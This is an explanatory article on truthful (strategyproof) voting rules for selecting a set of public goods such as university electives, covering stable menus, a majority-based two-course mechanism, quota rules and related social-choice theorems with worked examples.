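# Truthful voting rules for choosing a set of public goods

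## What does it mean to choose a set of public goods truthfully?

A truthful voting rule for public goods lets a group decide which shared services to provide, and no member can ever do better by misstating what she wants. For example, a university department might need to choose which online electives to run next year. The courses have no cap on enrolment, so one more student takes nothing away from the others. But each course takes up a lecturer's time, which is wasted if nobody attends. The department therefore asks students to rank the courses and uses the rankings to decide which ones to run. A student who can guess how the department will count the rankings may be able to get a result she prefers by ranking dishonestly. The problem is to find a way of counting that treats all students alike and never lets any of them gain from a dishonest ranking.

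*Stable Menus of Public Goods* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Hart, 2024) studies a general form of this problem and points to the same structure in different settings. Any number of people can use a cash machine, but a machine in an inconvenient spot won't cover its cost, and if a convenient spot has no machine, some company will install one. Similarly, when hikers split up over several trails, a group that is too small may not be safe, and if enough hikers prefer a trail that isn't in the plan, they will go there together.

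### Agents, goods, menus and mechanisms

The model has *agents* (the students), numbered 1 to n, and *public goods* (the courses), numbered 1 to g. Each agent ranks the goods without ties. The ranking 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 means that the agent likes good 2 best and good 3 least. An agent may also submit a *truncated ranking*, which leaves out goods she values no more than getting nothing. For example, a student who lists only statistics would be at least as happy with no elective as with any of the others.

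A *menu* is the set of goods that the group provides, and it may be empty. Three courses allow eight possible menus, and six allow 64. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the agents' reported rankings into a menu. Honesty matters because the menu depends only on these reports.

### Two ways to value a menu

An agent's ranking of single goods does not determine how she ranks sets of goods. Suppose she prefers x to y. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) argue in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that six different rankings of {x}, {y} and {x, y} are defensible, and that the right one depends on what it means to receive a set.

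Under *unit demand*, each agent uses only the good she likes best in the chosen set and is indifferent to the rest. If she prefers x to y, then {x, y} is exactly as good for her as {x}, and both are better than {y}. A student with room for one elective has preferences like this. Extra courses never hurt her, and they help only if she prefers one of them to every course already offered.

When a council passes two bills, both apply to every resident, who can't keep the one she prefers and ignore the other. As Barberà and colleagues note, a person who prefers x to y may then rank {x, y} first (she likes both), between {x} and {y} (she likes x and dislikes y), or last (she dislikes both). Because the ranking x ≻ y is the same in all three cases, a mechanism also needs information about which goods each voter wants at all. Results about such mechanisms usually assume *separable preferences*, under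 which adding a good the voter likes improves any set and adding one she dislikes worsens any set.

One misreport can change its character between these two readings. Take goods 1 and 2 and a voter who prefers 2 to 1. Suppose that her honest ballot leads to the menu {1, 2}, and that some dishonest ballot would lead to {2} alone. If the goods are courses and she has unit demand, she sits in course 2 either way and has gained nothing. If they are bills and she would rather bill 1 failed, the dishonest ballot has got rid of it for her, a plain gain. (Had she mildly liked bill 1, the same ballot would have cost her something.)

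It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a mechanism rewards lying before saying what the voters care about. Fish and colleagues use these two menus to warn against borrowing results too quickly. Under the Duggan–Schwartz theorem, which concerns voting rules that can return several winners, the move from {1, 2} to {2} counts as a profitable manipulation, but under unit demand it does not.

### Strategyproof and anonymous

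The definitions below assume unit demand. Let a(i, O) be the good that agent i uses when the menu is O, or "nothing" if O contains no good on her list. Let P be a list of rankings, one per agent, and let M(P) be the menu that mechanism M selects when the reports are P. The mechanism is *strategyproof* if, for every agent i, every P in which i reports her true ranking, and every P′ that differs from P only in i's report, i likes a(i, M(P)) at least as much as a(i, M(P′)).

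Under a truthful rule, a voter can never get a good she likes better by casting a false ballot instead of an honest one, whatever the other ballots contain and whether or not they are truthful. This is a stronger requirement than honesty being usually best, or best when the others are honest too. A false ballot may still change which goods are chosen, as long as the change does not benefit the voter who cast it.

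Under a strategyproof mechanism, students don't need to predict how others will vote, so those with more time or better information have no advantage over those who just write down what they like. The department also needs honest rankings because it uses the ballots to decide whether a course will fill. If students misreport their preferences, a course that looks full on the ballots may end up empty.

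Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve. The department could run only student 1's first choice and ignore everybody else. Student 1 would have no reason to lie, and no one else could gain by lying because their reports would have no effect. *Anonymity* excludes this mechanism. A mechanism is anonymous if reshuffling the same rankings among the agents never changes the menu.

Even together, the two conditions allow a mechanism that runs every course every year and ignores the ballots. This mechanism is anonymous and strategyproof, and it gives each student her favourite course, but it also pays lecturers for courses that nobody takes. A further condition must make the set of courses offered depend on demand.

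### Stable menus

Fish and colleagues define a stable menu using two thresholds, t and u. A menu is *t-feasible* if at least t agents use each good on it. Fish (2026), in *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, a sequel under the same main title, describes this as requiring that each good "justify its existence". The second threshold protects people whose preferred good is missing. The *lobby* for an absent good consists of the agents who prefer it to everything on the menu, and a menu is *u-uncontestable* if no absent good has a lobby of u or more. A menu that meets both conditions is *stable*, or (t, u)-stable when the thresholds matter. In one of Fish and colleagues' examples, a small department with six electives has t = 11 and u = 21. A course needs at least 11 students to run, and the department cannot leave out a course that 21 or more students prefer to everything on offer.

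For a good j outside the set O, let |j ≻ O| be the number of agents who list j and prefer it to every good in O. When O is the menu, this is the size of the lobby for j. A good j on the menu has |j ≻ O∖{j}| users, where O∖{j} is the menu without j. So t-feasibility requires |j ≻ O∖{j}| ≥ t for every good j on the menu, and u-uncontestability requires |j ≻ O| < u for every good j off it.

Six students and three courses, A, B and C, are enough to see this at work:

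- Students 1 and 2: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Student 3: A ≻ C ≻ B
- Student 4: B ≻ C ≻ A
- Student 5: B ≻ A ≻ C
- Student 6: C ≻ B ≻ A

Let t = 2 and u = 3. Take the menu {A, C}. Students 1, 2, 3 and 5 use A, so |A ≻ {C}| = 4, and students 4 and 6 use C, so |C ≻ {A}| = 2. Both courses reach the minimum of two. Only students 4 and 5 prefer the missing course B to both A and C, so |B ≻ {A, C}| = 2, one short of the three that would make the menu contestable. The menu is stable. The same arithmetic for all eight menus gives:

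| Menu | Users of each course | Lobby for each missing course | Stable for t = 2, u = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | none | A 6, B 6, C 6 | no, every lobby is too large |
| {A} | A 6 | B 3, C 2 | no, B's lobby is too large |
| {B} | B 6 | A 3, C 2 | no, A's lobby is too large |
| {C} | C 6 | A 4, B 4 | no, both lobbies are too large |
| {A, B} | A 3, B 3 | C 1 | yes |
| {A, C} | A 4, C 2 | B 2 | yes |
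| {B, C} | B 4, C 2 | A 3 | no, A's lobby is too large |
| {A, B, C} | A 3, B 2, C 1 | none | no, C has too few users |

Removing courses from the menu makes t-feasibility easier to satisfy but u-uncontestability harder. When a course is removed, its users move to the remaining courses or go home, so no remaining course loses users. Raising t therefore rules out larger menus. At t = 3, {A, C} fails because C has two users, and at t = 4 even {A, B} fails. When a course is added, the lobbies for those still missing can only shrink, because some lobbyists may now be content. Lowering u therefore rules out smaller menus. At u = 2, the two supporters of B are enough to overturn {A, C}. At u = 1, a single dissatisfied student counts as a lobby, so only the full menu is uncontestable. If the department sets both thresholds at 4, the stable menus are {A} and {B}.

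With t = 2 and u = 3 there are two stable menus, {A, B} and {A, C}, and the mechanism has to pick one. Suppose it picks {A, C}. Student 4, whose true ranking is B ≻ C ≻ A, then gets C, her second choice. If she had kept B first but swapped her other two choices, reporting B ≻ A ≻ C, the department would have counted her as a user of A under {A, C}. That would have left C with one user and made the menu infeasible. {A, B} would then have been the only stable menu, so the department would have had to run it, and she would have got B. Any stable mechanism that picks {A, C} on the honest ballots can be manipulated this way. Picking {A, B} instead removes her incentive to lie, but a strategyproof mechanism must remove every such incentive, for every student and every possible set of ballots.

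### Why no money changes hands

Payments would make truthful voting easier to achieve. A department that could charge a student for the harm her ballot does to others could make many lies unprofitable, and Schummer and Vohra (2011) note in *Mechanism Design without Money* that payments allow a rich class of strategyproof rules. They also explain that designers often cannot use payments, because ethics or institutions may forbid them, as the law does for organ donation, and many political decisions have to be made without them. Payments are also unavailable in the cases here, since in the model of Fish and colleagues a university cannot charge more for one course than for another, and cash machines have fixed fees.

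Without money, a truthful rule needs another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which only dictatorial rules are strategyproof when voters may hold any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible. Schummer and Vohra avoid this result by restricting the preferences that voters can have. Unit demand is one such restriction, since it assumes that a student does not care which other courses run alongside her own.

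### Committees and matchings

Choosing a menu is much like electing a committee, and the two problems share some mathematics, but a committee's size is usually fixed in advance. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) defines a multiwinner rule as one that takes the votes and a number k and returns committees of exactly k members. This suits a parliament whose size the constitution fixes. The department has no fixed k, so the ballots must also determine the number of courses.

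Fewer papers cover committees of variable size, and *The Complexity of Multiwinner Voting Rules with Variable Number of Winners* (Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon, 2017) collects reasons for wanting them. Baseball writers, for example, elect to the Hall of Fame every player whom at least 75 per cent of them approve, so each player's election depends only on his own approvals. Under unit demand, however, a course's enrolment depends on which other courses run. In the example above, C has two users when it runs with A alone but only one when it runs with both A and B.

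The department's problem is closer to choosing what Faliszewski and colleagues call a representative committee, where a voter is satisfied as soon as one member she approves of is elected. One of their rules selects the smallest committee that satisfies every voter who approves of anyone. But that rule will elect a member for a single voter if no other candidate can represent her, which a minimum use of two or more would not allow.

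When the size of the set isn't fixed, a rule needs some way to limit it. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) observes that the Thiele methods, a well-known family of committee rules, always give their top score to the set of all candidates, so versions for variable size often include a penalty for larger sets. Unit demand also favors larger sets, since the full menu gives every student her first choice. The threshold t limits the size of the set here, as the penalty does for Thiele methods.

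The other related field is matching, the theory of assigning students to places. *Course Allocation with Credits via Stable Matching* (Rodríguez and Manlove, 2025) models courses that each have an upper quota and rank their applicants, perhaps by seniority or grades. A matching is stable if no student and course would both prefer to change it between themselves. These concerns arise because seats are scarce, whereas a public good has no capacity limit, so no student is turned away in favour of another.

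Both problems can involve a minimum, since some courses need a certain number of students to run. Rodríguez and Manlove distinguish a version in which every course must reach its lower quota from one in which a course may close instead. The version with closures closely resembles menu selection. *Integer programming methods for special college admissions problems* (2014) also has a counterpart of the lobby. In that paper, a college may stay closed only if the students who would prefer it to their present place number fewer than its lower quota. The lower quota is thus both the number of students a college needs to run and the number that can force it to open, as if t and u were equal. Fish and colleagues let u be larger, so a group big enough to fill a course may still be too small to force the department to open it.

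A minimum also makes each student's presence valuable to the others. If a course needs ten students, the first nine can't take it unless a tenth enrolls. In the classic matching problem, a school with a free place can admit an acceptable student regardless of who else enrolls, and a stable solution always exists. With lower quotas and closures, a stable solution may not exist, and Rodríguez and Manlove report that deciding whether one does is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

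## How does the majority rule for two goods remove any reason to lie?

When there are only two courses to choose from, the department can treat all students alike, always pick a stable menu and give no student a reason to lie. Running every course that at least t students rank first does not achieve all of this. Suppose a course needs six students, and ten students split five against five. Neither course has six first choices, so the department runs neither, although all ten students would take either course if it were the only one offered. Any of the ten can also gain by lying. If she ranks the other course first, it has six first choices and runs, and she prefers her second choice to no course.

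Fish and colleagues avoid this problem with a mechanism "based upon majority voting, carefully tweaked" for the cases in which both goods or neither should be on the menu. They assume that u is at least t, since otherwise a stable menu may not exist, and that rankings are complete, meaning that every student ranks both courses and prefers either one to nothing. The only possible ballots are then 1 ≻ 2 and 2 ≻ 1. Let x1 be the number of students who report 1 ≻ 2 and x2 the number who report 2 ≻ 1, so x1 + x2 = n.

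The department then proceeds as follows:

1. If there are fewer than t students, it runs nothing.
2. If there are at least t students, and x1 and x2 are both at least t, it runs both courses.
3. In all other cases it runs the course that more students prefer, or course 1 if the vote is tied.

These instructions don't use the threshold u, the number of students it takes to force a course open. The department does need to know how many students it takes to fill a course.

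### Every menu is stable

*The empty menu.* The department runs nothing only when n is below t. The empty menu is t-feasible because it has no course with fewer than t students. Every student prefers either course to nothing, so the lobby for each course has n members, which is fewer than u because n < t ≤ u. No other menu would be stable, since even a course that everybody attended would have fewer than t students.

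If the department runs both courses, each student takes her favourite, so the courses have x1 and x2 users. The department runs both only if each number is at least t, which is what t-feasibility requires. No course is missing, so there are no lobbies.

Suppose the department runs course 1 alone because x1 ≥ x2. All n students take it, including those who prefer course 2, and n is at least t, so the menu is t-feasible. The lobby for course 2 consists of the x2 students who prefer it. The department uses a majority vote only when at least one of x1 and x2 is below t. Since x2 is no larger than x1, x2 must be below t, and therefore below u. If the department runs course 2 alone, then x2 > x1, and the same reasoning shows that x1 is below t.

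No lobby reaches t members in any of these cases, so the menu is (t, t)-stable. This is the strictest version of stability that u ≥ t allows, so the menu is also (t, u)-stable for every larger u. The students who miss out on their favourite course are always too few to fill it by themselves.

### Ten students and two thresholds

Suppose there are ten students and a course needs four.

| Prefer course 1 (x1) | Prefer course 2 (x2) | Menu | Users | Lobby for the missing course |
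|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 10 to 7 | {2} | course 2: 10 | course 1: 0 to 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 to 4 | {1, 2} | course 1: 4 to 6; course 2: 6 to 4 | none |
| 7 to 10 | 3 to 0 | {1} | course 1: 10 | course 2: 3 to 0 |

A student can change the outcome only when the count is near the edge of one of these ranges. Suppose three students prefer course 1 and seven prefer course 2, so only course 2 runs. The three would like a different outcome, but if one of them lies, the count becomes two against eight, and course 1 is even further from running. If one of the seven lies, the count becomes four against six, which adds course 1 to the menu, but she gains nothing because she already has her first choice.

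When four students support course 1 and six support course 2, both courses run and everyone gets her first choice. If one of the four cast a false ballot, course 1 would drop to three supporters and close, and she would lose the course she wants.

Now suppose that a course needs six students instead of four. Two courses would need twelve, so the department can never run both.

| Prefer course 1 (x1) | Prefer course 2 (x2) | Menu | Users | Lobby for the missing course |
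|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 10 to 6 | {2} | course 2: 10 | course 1: 0 to 4 |
| 5 | 5 | {1}, by the tie-break | course 1: 10 | course 2: 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 4 to 0 | {1} | course 1: 10 | course 2: 4 to 0 |

This is plain majority rule, with ties going to course 1. A five-against-five split gave voters a reason to lie under the simpler rule, but it no longer does. If a supporter of course 2 switched, course 1 would still win, and if a supporter of course 1 switched, course 2 would win instead.

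The mechanism treats the students alike, but its tie-break favours course 1. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, avoids this by defining simple majority so that a tie returns both options. The department can't run both courses, because each would have five students and need six. If u is ten or less, it can't drop both either, since all ten students would lobby for a course. It has to pick one, and the counts give no reason to prefer either.

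### Why a false ballot never helps

Fish and colleagues' proof has three steps. They treat the second as an observation, but it requires a short check of cases.

**The menu depends only on the two counts.** To apply the rule, the department needs only x1 and x2, because n is their sum. The pair (x1, x2) is therefore a *summary statistic*, a short list of numbers, computed from the reports, that determines the menu. Ten students can fill in their ballots in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but these give only eleven different pairs, from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The rule is anonymous because the counts stay the same when students exchange ballots. M(x1, x2) denotes the resulting menu.

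A student who prefers course 1 can lie only by reporting 2 ≻ 1, which changes the counts from (x1, x2) to (x1 − 1, x2 + 1). If a student who prefers course 2 lies, the counts change to (x1 + 1, x2 − 1).

**Moving a vote to a course can add only that course.** This is what it means for the rule to be *monotone*. In symbols, let e1 = (1, −1) and e2 = (−1, 1), so that adding ej to the counts moves one vote to course j. The claim is that

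M(x + ej) ∖ M(x) ⊆ {j},

where x = (x1, x2) and the left-hand side is the set of courses on the new menu that were not on the old one.

Suppose that one vote moves from course 2 to course 1. The claim would be false only if this brought course 2 onto the menu. There are four possible starting menus:

- **Empty.** There are fewer than t students. Moving a vote doesn't change their number, so the menu stays empty.
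- **{1, 2}.** Both courses are already running, so neither can be added. Course 2 may close, if it had exactly t supporters.
- **{2}.** Course 2 is already running, so only course 1 can be added. It may join course 2 or replace it.
- **{1}.** This is the only menu from which course 2 could newly enter. The department chose course 1 by majority, so x1 ≥ x2 and, as in the stability proof, x2 < t. After the move, course 2 has x2 − 1 supporters, still below t, so the department can't run both. Course 1 has gained a vote and course 2 has lost one, so course 1 is now strictly ahead. The menu is still {1}.

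For a vote that moves from course 1 to course 2, the argument is the same with the labels exchanged, except that the tie-break must be checked separately because it is the only part of the rule that isn't symmetric. If the menu is {2}, then x2 > x1 and x1 < t. The move widens course 2's lead by two votes, so it can't produce a tie, and x1 − 1 is still below t, so the menu stays {2}.

Both tables show this pattern. As x1 rises from 0 to 10, course 1 comes onto the menu and stays there, while course 2 drops off and never returns.

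**A student can't get her preferred course onto the menu by lying.** Suppose she prefers course j to the other course, k. If there are fewer than t students, the department runs nothing, whatever she reports. If there are at least t, it always runs something. When her honest ballot leads to a menu that includes j, she gets her first choice and can't do better. Otherwise the menu is {k}. Her only possible lie is to vote for k instead of j, which can't bring j onto the menu, so she takes k whether she lies or not.

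This holds whatever ballots the others cast, so the mechanism is strategyproof. It concerns one student acting alone, with one ballot.

The last step relies on each student judging a menu by the best course on it. Grossi calls a voter who compares sets of winners this way an "optimistic" manipulator. When an election ends in a tie, such a voter may be wrong to assume that her favourite among the winners will get the job. Under unit demand, a student takes no such risk, because the value of a menu to her is the value of its best course.

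### The same rule as a pair of quotas

The three instructions can be boiled down to one number per course. Fish and colleagues don't write their mechanism this way, but the form follows from the definitions. When there are at least t students,

- course 1 runs exactly when x1 ≥ min(t, ⌈n/2⌉);
- course 2 runs exactly when x2 ≥ min(t, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1).

Here ⌈n/2⌉ is half the number of students, rounded up, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half the number rounded down. Each course has a *quota*, the number of supporters it needs to run.

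Course 1 runs exactly when x1 ≥ t or x1 ≥ x2. If x1 ≥ t, then either x2 is also at least t and both courses run, or x2 is below t and course 1 wins the majority vote because x1 > x2. If x1 ≥ x2, then either both counts reach t and both courses run, or the department takes a majority vote, which course 1 wins or ties. If neither condition holds, x1 is below both t and x2, so course 2 runs alone. Because x2 = n − x1, the condition x1 ≥ x2 is equivalent to x1 ≥ n/2 and, since x1 is a whole number, to x1 ≥ ⌈n/2⌉. Course 1 therefore runs when x1 reaches either t or ⌈n/2⌉, so its quota is the smaller of the two.

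By the same argument, course 2 runs exactly when x2 ≥ t or x2 > x1. The second inequality is strict because course 2 loses ties. To satisfy it, course 2 needs more than half the votes, which means at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1.

With ten students and t = 4, both quotas are 4. With t = 6 they are 5 and 6, and the one-vote difference is the tie-break. If t stays at 4 and the number of students varies, the quotas are:

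| Students (n) | Quota for course 1 | Quota for course 2 | Possible menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | none | none | empty |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | {1}, {2} |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | {1}, {2} |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | {1}, {2} |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | {1}, {2} |
| 8 or more | 4 | 4 | {1}, {2}, {1, 2} |

A quota can be lower than t because the quota counts the students who like a course best, while t counts the students who would use it, and these numbers can be quite different when a course runs alone. For example, with six students and a minimum of four per course, course 1 can run with only three supporters. Course 2 then doesn't run, so the three students who wanted it take course 1 instead, which gives course 1 six users.

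The majority vote makes a difference only when there are fewer than 2t students. Below that number the two courses can't both have t supporters, so the department never runs both and majority decides everything. With 2t students or more, at least one course must have t supporters, because otherwise there would be at most 2t − 2 students. If only one course has them, it is also the more popular one, and a majority vote just confirms what the threshold t had already settled. (With exactly 2t − 1 students, a majority means t votes, so the two tests coincide.)

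If u = t, stability left Fish and colleagues hardly any choice in designing the rule. When both courses have at least t supporters, both must run, because leaving either one out would create a lobby of at least t. When only one course has that many, it must run alone. Stability leaves the choice open only when neither course does but there are at least t students in all. Then {1} and {2} are both stable, and the rule must choose between them without giving students a reason to lie.

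Grossi proves that, among rules that always pick exactly one of two options, simple majority is the only one that is strategyproof and treats all voters alike and both options alike. When the number of students n is odd and at least u but below 2t, a stable mechanism has to pick exactly one course, so his theorem applies. If the department didn't need to treat the courses alike, it could use other truthful rules, such as running course 1 whenever neither course had t supporters.

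The quotas also ensure that the department never leaves a large enough group with nothing. Since ⌈n/2⌉ + ⌊n/2⌋ = n, the two quotas never add up to more than n + 1. If both courses missed their quotas, each would be at least one vote short, and x1 + x2 would be at most n − 1. But every student supports one course or the other, so the votes add up to n, and at least one course must reach its quota. The simpler rule that runs only courses with t first choices doesn't guarantee this. With ten students and t = 6, both quotas are 6, which adds up to 12, and neither course runs if the students split five against five.

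When the rule is stated this way, a student can see why she should vote honestly. The quotas depend only on n and t, and she can't change either by ranking the courses differently. A false ballot takes away a vote that would have counted towards the quota of the course she wants. She also doesn't need to compromise to avoid getting nothing, because some course always runs when there are at least t students. Her ballot matters to her only when her favourite has just enough supporters, including her, to meet its quota. A false ballot would then stop that course from running, or let the other course run in its place.

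The mechanism thus belongs to a well-known type of rule called voting by quotas. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) defines this as a rule that chooses an object exactly when enough voters include it in their favourite set. Voters under that definition may support any number of objects, while each student here supports exactly one course.

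## When are counts and monotonicity enough?

For any number of goods, counts can replace ballots under any anonymous mechanism, not only the majority-based one. Whether monotonicity then rules out every profitable lie depends on what the group is choosing and what agents may write on their ballots.

### From ballots to counts

An anonymous mechanism's choice of menu depends only on how many agents submitted each ranking. There are g! complete rankings of g goods, which gives two counts for two goods, six for three, 24 for four and 120 for five. The counts add up to n, so for a given n any one of them follows from the rest. With two goods, this leaves a single number, x1.

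Six counts are still easier to handle than the ballots. Ten students can rank three courses in 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 ways, but these give only 3,003 different lists of counts. A rule that uses only first choices needs just g counts, one per good, which reduces the 3,003 lists to 66. Truncated rankings increase the number of possible ballots to five with two goods (1 ≻ 2, 2 ≻ 1, only 1, only 2, and a blank) and sixteen with three.

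Counts also make it easier to check for profitable lies. If an agent with true ranking r reports s instead, the count for r falls by one, the count for s rises by one and the other counts stay the same. An anonymous mechanism is strategyproof if no such change leads to a menu from which an agent with ranking r gets a good she likes better. With two goods and complete rankings, there are two kinds of change, one in each direction. With three goods there are 6 × 5 = 30, and with four there are 24 × 23 = 552. If the rule uses only first choices, the numbers for three and four goods are 6 and 12. The two-good proof is short partly because each agent has only one possible lie.

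Stability translates into counts as well. Take three goods and the menu {1, 2}, and write x312 for the number of agents who report 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2, and so on. The menu is stable exactly when

- x123 + x132 + x312 ≥ t (good 1 has enough users),
- x213 + x231 + x321 ≥ t (good 2 has enough users),
- x312 + x321 ≤ u − 1 (the lobby for good 3 is too small).

The agents who like good 3 best split between the other two goods, and a rule that uses only first choices has no information about how they split. Fish and colleagues write down g inequalities of this kind for every menu. Each list of counts is a point in space, and each menu has a region of points at which it is stable. For every point, a stable mechanism picks a menu whose region contains that point. To be strategyproof, it must also ensure that no agent ever gains by moving the point one step.

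### A choice between two options

Suppose a group of n voters must choose exactly one of two options, a and b, and no voter is indifferent between them. Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that the anonymous strategyproof rules are exactly the *quota majority methods*. Each of these rules picks a if at least k voters choose it, and b otherwise (Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao, 2020, *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*). The quota k can be any whole number from 0 to n + 1, which gives n + 2 rules. The group always gets a when k = 0 and always gets b when k = n + 1.

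Let m be the number of voters who report a. An anonymous rule assigns a or b to each value of m from 0 to n. Suppose it picks a at some m but b at m + 1. When m + 1 voters really prefer a, any one of them can report b, lower the count to m and get a. A strategyproof rule therefore can't switch from a to b as m rises, so it must pick a exactly when m reaches some threshold. Conversely, no voter gains by lying under a threshold rule, for the same reason as with the course quotas. For ten voters there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 anonymous rules, and 12 of them are strategyproof.

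Monotonicity and truthfulness are therefore equivalent for a choice between two options. The argument also covers menus of two goods, as long as rankings are complete and the menu is never empty. A student who prefers course 1 cares only about whether it runs, because if it doesn't, she gets course 2. If course 1 ran with m supporters but not with m + 1, one of the m + 1 would have a reason to lie. So course 1 has a quota q1, and by the same reasoning course 2 has a quota q2. The menu is never empty exactly when q1 + q2 ≤ n + 1. For ten students, 78 pairs of quotas meet this condition, giving 78 anonymous strategyproof rules that always run at least one course. The majority-based mechanism uses one of these pairs for each value of t up to ten.

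If some voters are indifferent between the two options, a single quota may not produce a winner. With 11 voters and a quota of 5, option a needs five supporters and option b needs seven. If four voters want a, six want b and one is indifferent, neither has enough. Basile and colleagues deal with this by using a sequence of quotas. Under the first quota, k0, option a wins with at least k0 supporters and b wins with at least n + 1 − k0, where n is the number of voters. If neither has enough, the group tries a second quota, k1, in the same way, and so on. The last quota is either 0 or n + 1, which always produces a winner.

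In one of their examples, 11 people decide whether to replace the status quo b with a. The change needs at least two supporters, and if it has four or fewer, it also needs fewer than seven opponents. The quotas 5, 2 and 12, applied in that order, give this rule. Under the quota of 5, a wins with at least five supporters and b wins with at least seven. If neither has enough, the quota of 2 applies, so a needs only two supporters and b needs ten. If neither has enough again, b wins under the quota of 12, because a would need twelve supporters and there are only 11 people. In the four-against-six case above, a wins at the second quota.

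When voters may be indifferent, an anonymous rule for two options depends on two counts, the supporters of a and the supporters of b. Monotonicity is still all that truthfulness requires. If the rule picks a, it must keep picking a when an indifferent voter starts to support a, or when a supporter of b becomes indifferent. Basile and colleagues prove that every anonymous strategyproof rule has this form, and that there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ such rules for n voters. For 11 voters that makes 4,096, compared with 13 when everyone has a strict preference.

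Sometimes a rule needs separate counts because the planner knows that voters come in different kinds. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) considers where to build something like a train station, which some residents want close by and others want far away. The planner knows each resident's group and has to treat residents alike only within each group. When the choice comes down to two neighbouring sites, the rule sets a quota for each group and picks the left-hand site if both groups meet their quotas.

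### One winner from many options

Monotonicity and truthfulness also coincide when a rule must pick exactly one winner from any number of options and voters may submit any strict ranking. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1977, but their monotonicity condition is stronger than the everyday idea that extra support shouldn't hurt a winner. They call it *strong positive association*. Muller (1982), in *Stability of Aggregation Procedures, Ultrafilters, and Simple Games*, states it as follows. Let Vxy(P) be the set of voters who prefer x to y when the ballots are P, and let d(P) be the winner. Then for any two lists of ballots P and P′,

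if d(P) = x, and Vxy(P′) ⊇ Vxy(P) for every y ≠ x, then d(P′) = x.

In words, if x wins, it must still win after voters raise x or reorder the other options, as long as no voter moves another option from below x to above it. By the theorem, a single-winner rule on all strict rankings is strategyproof if and only if it meets this condition.

In *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, Brandt (2010) calls the same condition Maskin-monotonicity and describes it in terms of swaps of neighbouring options on one ballot. The winner must still win after any swap that doesn't move it down. He distinguishes this from plain monotonicity, which requires only that the winner still win after a swap that moves it up.

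Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, shows why this difference matters. Suppose three of seven voters rank A first, three rank B first, and the last voter reports her true ranking, C ≻ B ≻ A. Ties go to A, so A wins. If she reports B ≻ C ≻ A instead, B wins by four votes to three. Strong positive association requires A to keep winning, because she ranks A last on both ballots. Plurality satisfies plain monotonicity, since a winner never loses by moving up a ballot, but she still gets a better result by lying.

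Both halves of the equivalence have short proofs. To show that the condition implies truthfulness, suppose that a voter gets a when she is honest and b when she lies, and that she prefers b to a. A third ballot, her true ranking with b moved to the top, leads to a contradiction. When she switches to it from her honest ballot, a doesn't fall below anything it was ranked above, because b was already above a. So a must win. When she switches to it from her lie, b moves to the top, so it doesn't fall below anything either, and b must win. But a and b can't both win, so no lie can get her an outcome she prefers. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses this argument.

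For the converse, suppose that a strategyproof rule picks x, and that one voter then changes her ranking from R to R′ without moving anything from below x to above it. Suppose this changes the winner to y. She must prefer x to y under R, or else a voter with ranking R would gain by reporting R′. She also prefers x to y under R′, since nothing has overtaken x. But then a voter whose true ranking is R′ would gain by reporting R. This contradicts strategyproofness, so x still wins. If several voters change their rankings, the argument applies to them one at a time.

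The first of these proofs needs a third ballot, different from both the true ranking and the lie, so it can fail if some rankings are not allowed. *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness* (Klaus and Bochet, 2013) therefore gives separate conditions on the permitted preferences for each direction of the equivalence. Brandt notes that monotonicity still implies truthfulness on many restricted sets of rankings.

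With at least three options, a single-winner rule that meets the monotonicity condition and always picks an option when everyone ranks it first must be a dictatorship. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014) and *A Topological Proof* use the name "Muller–Satterthwaite theorem" for this impossibility result. An anonymous rule can't have a dictator, so if it is strategyproof and voters may submit any strict ranking, at most two options can ever win, as in Moulin's case.

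### When the outcome is a set

The Muller–Satterthwaite condition can't be applied directly by treating each of the 2ᵍ menus as an option, because it assumes strict rankings and unit demand creates ties. A student who prefers course 1 to course 2, for example, is indifferent between {1} and {1, 2}. The usual way to extend the condition to ties is to require that a winning menu still win after ballots change if, for every voter, no menu that was tied with or below it is now above it. But {1, 2} is always tied for best on every student's ranking, whatever her preferences between the courses. If the department ran both courses for one set of ballots, it would therefore have to run both for every set.

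The majority-based mechanism is strategyproof, even though it can run both courses for some sets of ballots and only one for others. The extended condition is therefore stronger than strategyproofness.

Brandt proposes a different condition, *set-monotonicity*, for rules that return a set of winners. If a voter moves a losing option down her ballot, the set of winners must not change. With two goods, complete rankings and a menu that is never empty, this is equivalent to Fish and colleagues' monotonicity. If only course 2 runs and one of course 1's supporters switches to course 2, both conditions require that course 2 still run alone. If both courses run, there is no losing course to move down, and changing one ballot can only leave the menu unchanged or remove a course.

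With three or more goods, set-monotonicity protects voters against a different kind of manipulation. Brandt proves that it makes a rule strategyproof in Jerry Kelly's sense. Under Kelly's definition, a voter gains only if everything in the new set is at least as good for her as everything in the old one, and something in the new set is strictly better than something in the old one. Such a voter doesn't know which of the winners she will end up with, whereas a voter with unit demand chooses from the winners herself.

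One of Brandt's examples of a set-monotonic rule picks the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and returns all the options if there is no such winner. Suppose a department used this rule with three students:

- Student 1: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Student 2: B ≻ C ≻ A
- Student 3: C ≻ B ≻ A

Course B beats A and C by two votes to one, so B runs alone. If student 3 reports C ≻ A ≻ B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No course beats both others, so all three run and student 3 gets C, her favourite. She hasn't gained in Kelly's sense, because the new set includes A, which she likes less than B, but she has gained under unit demand, because she can ignore A.

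### A monotone rule that sometimes offers nothing

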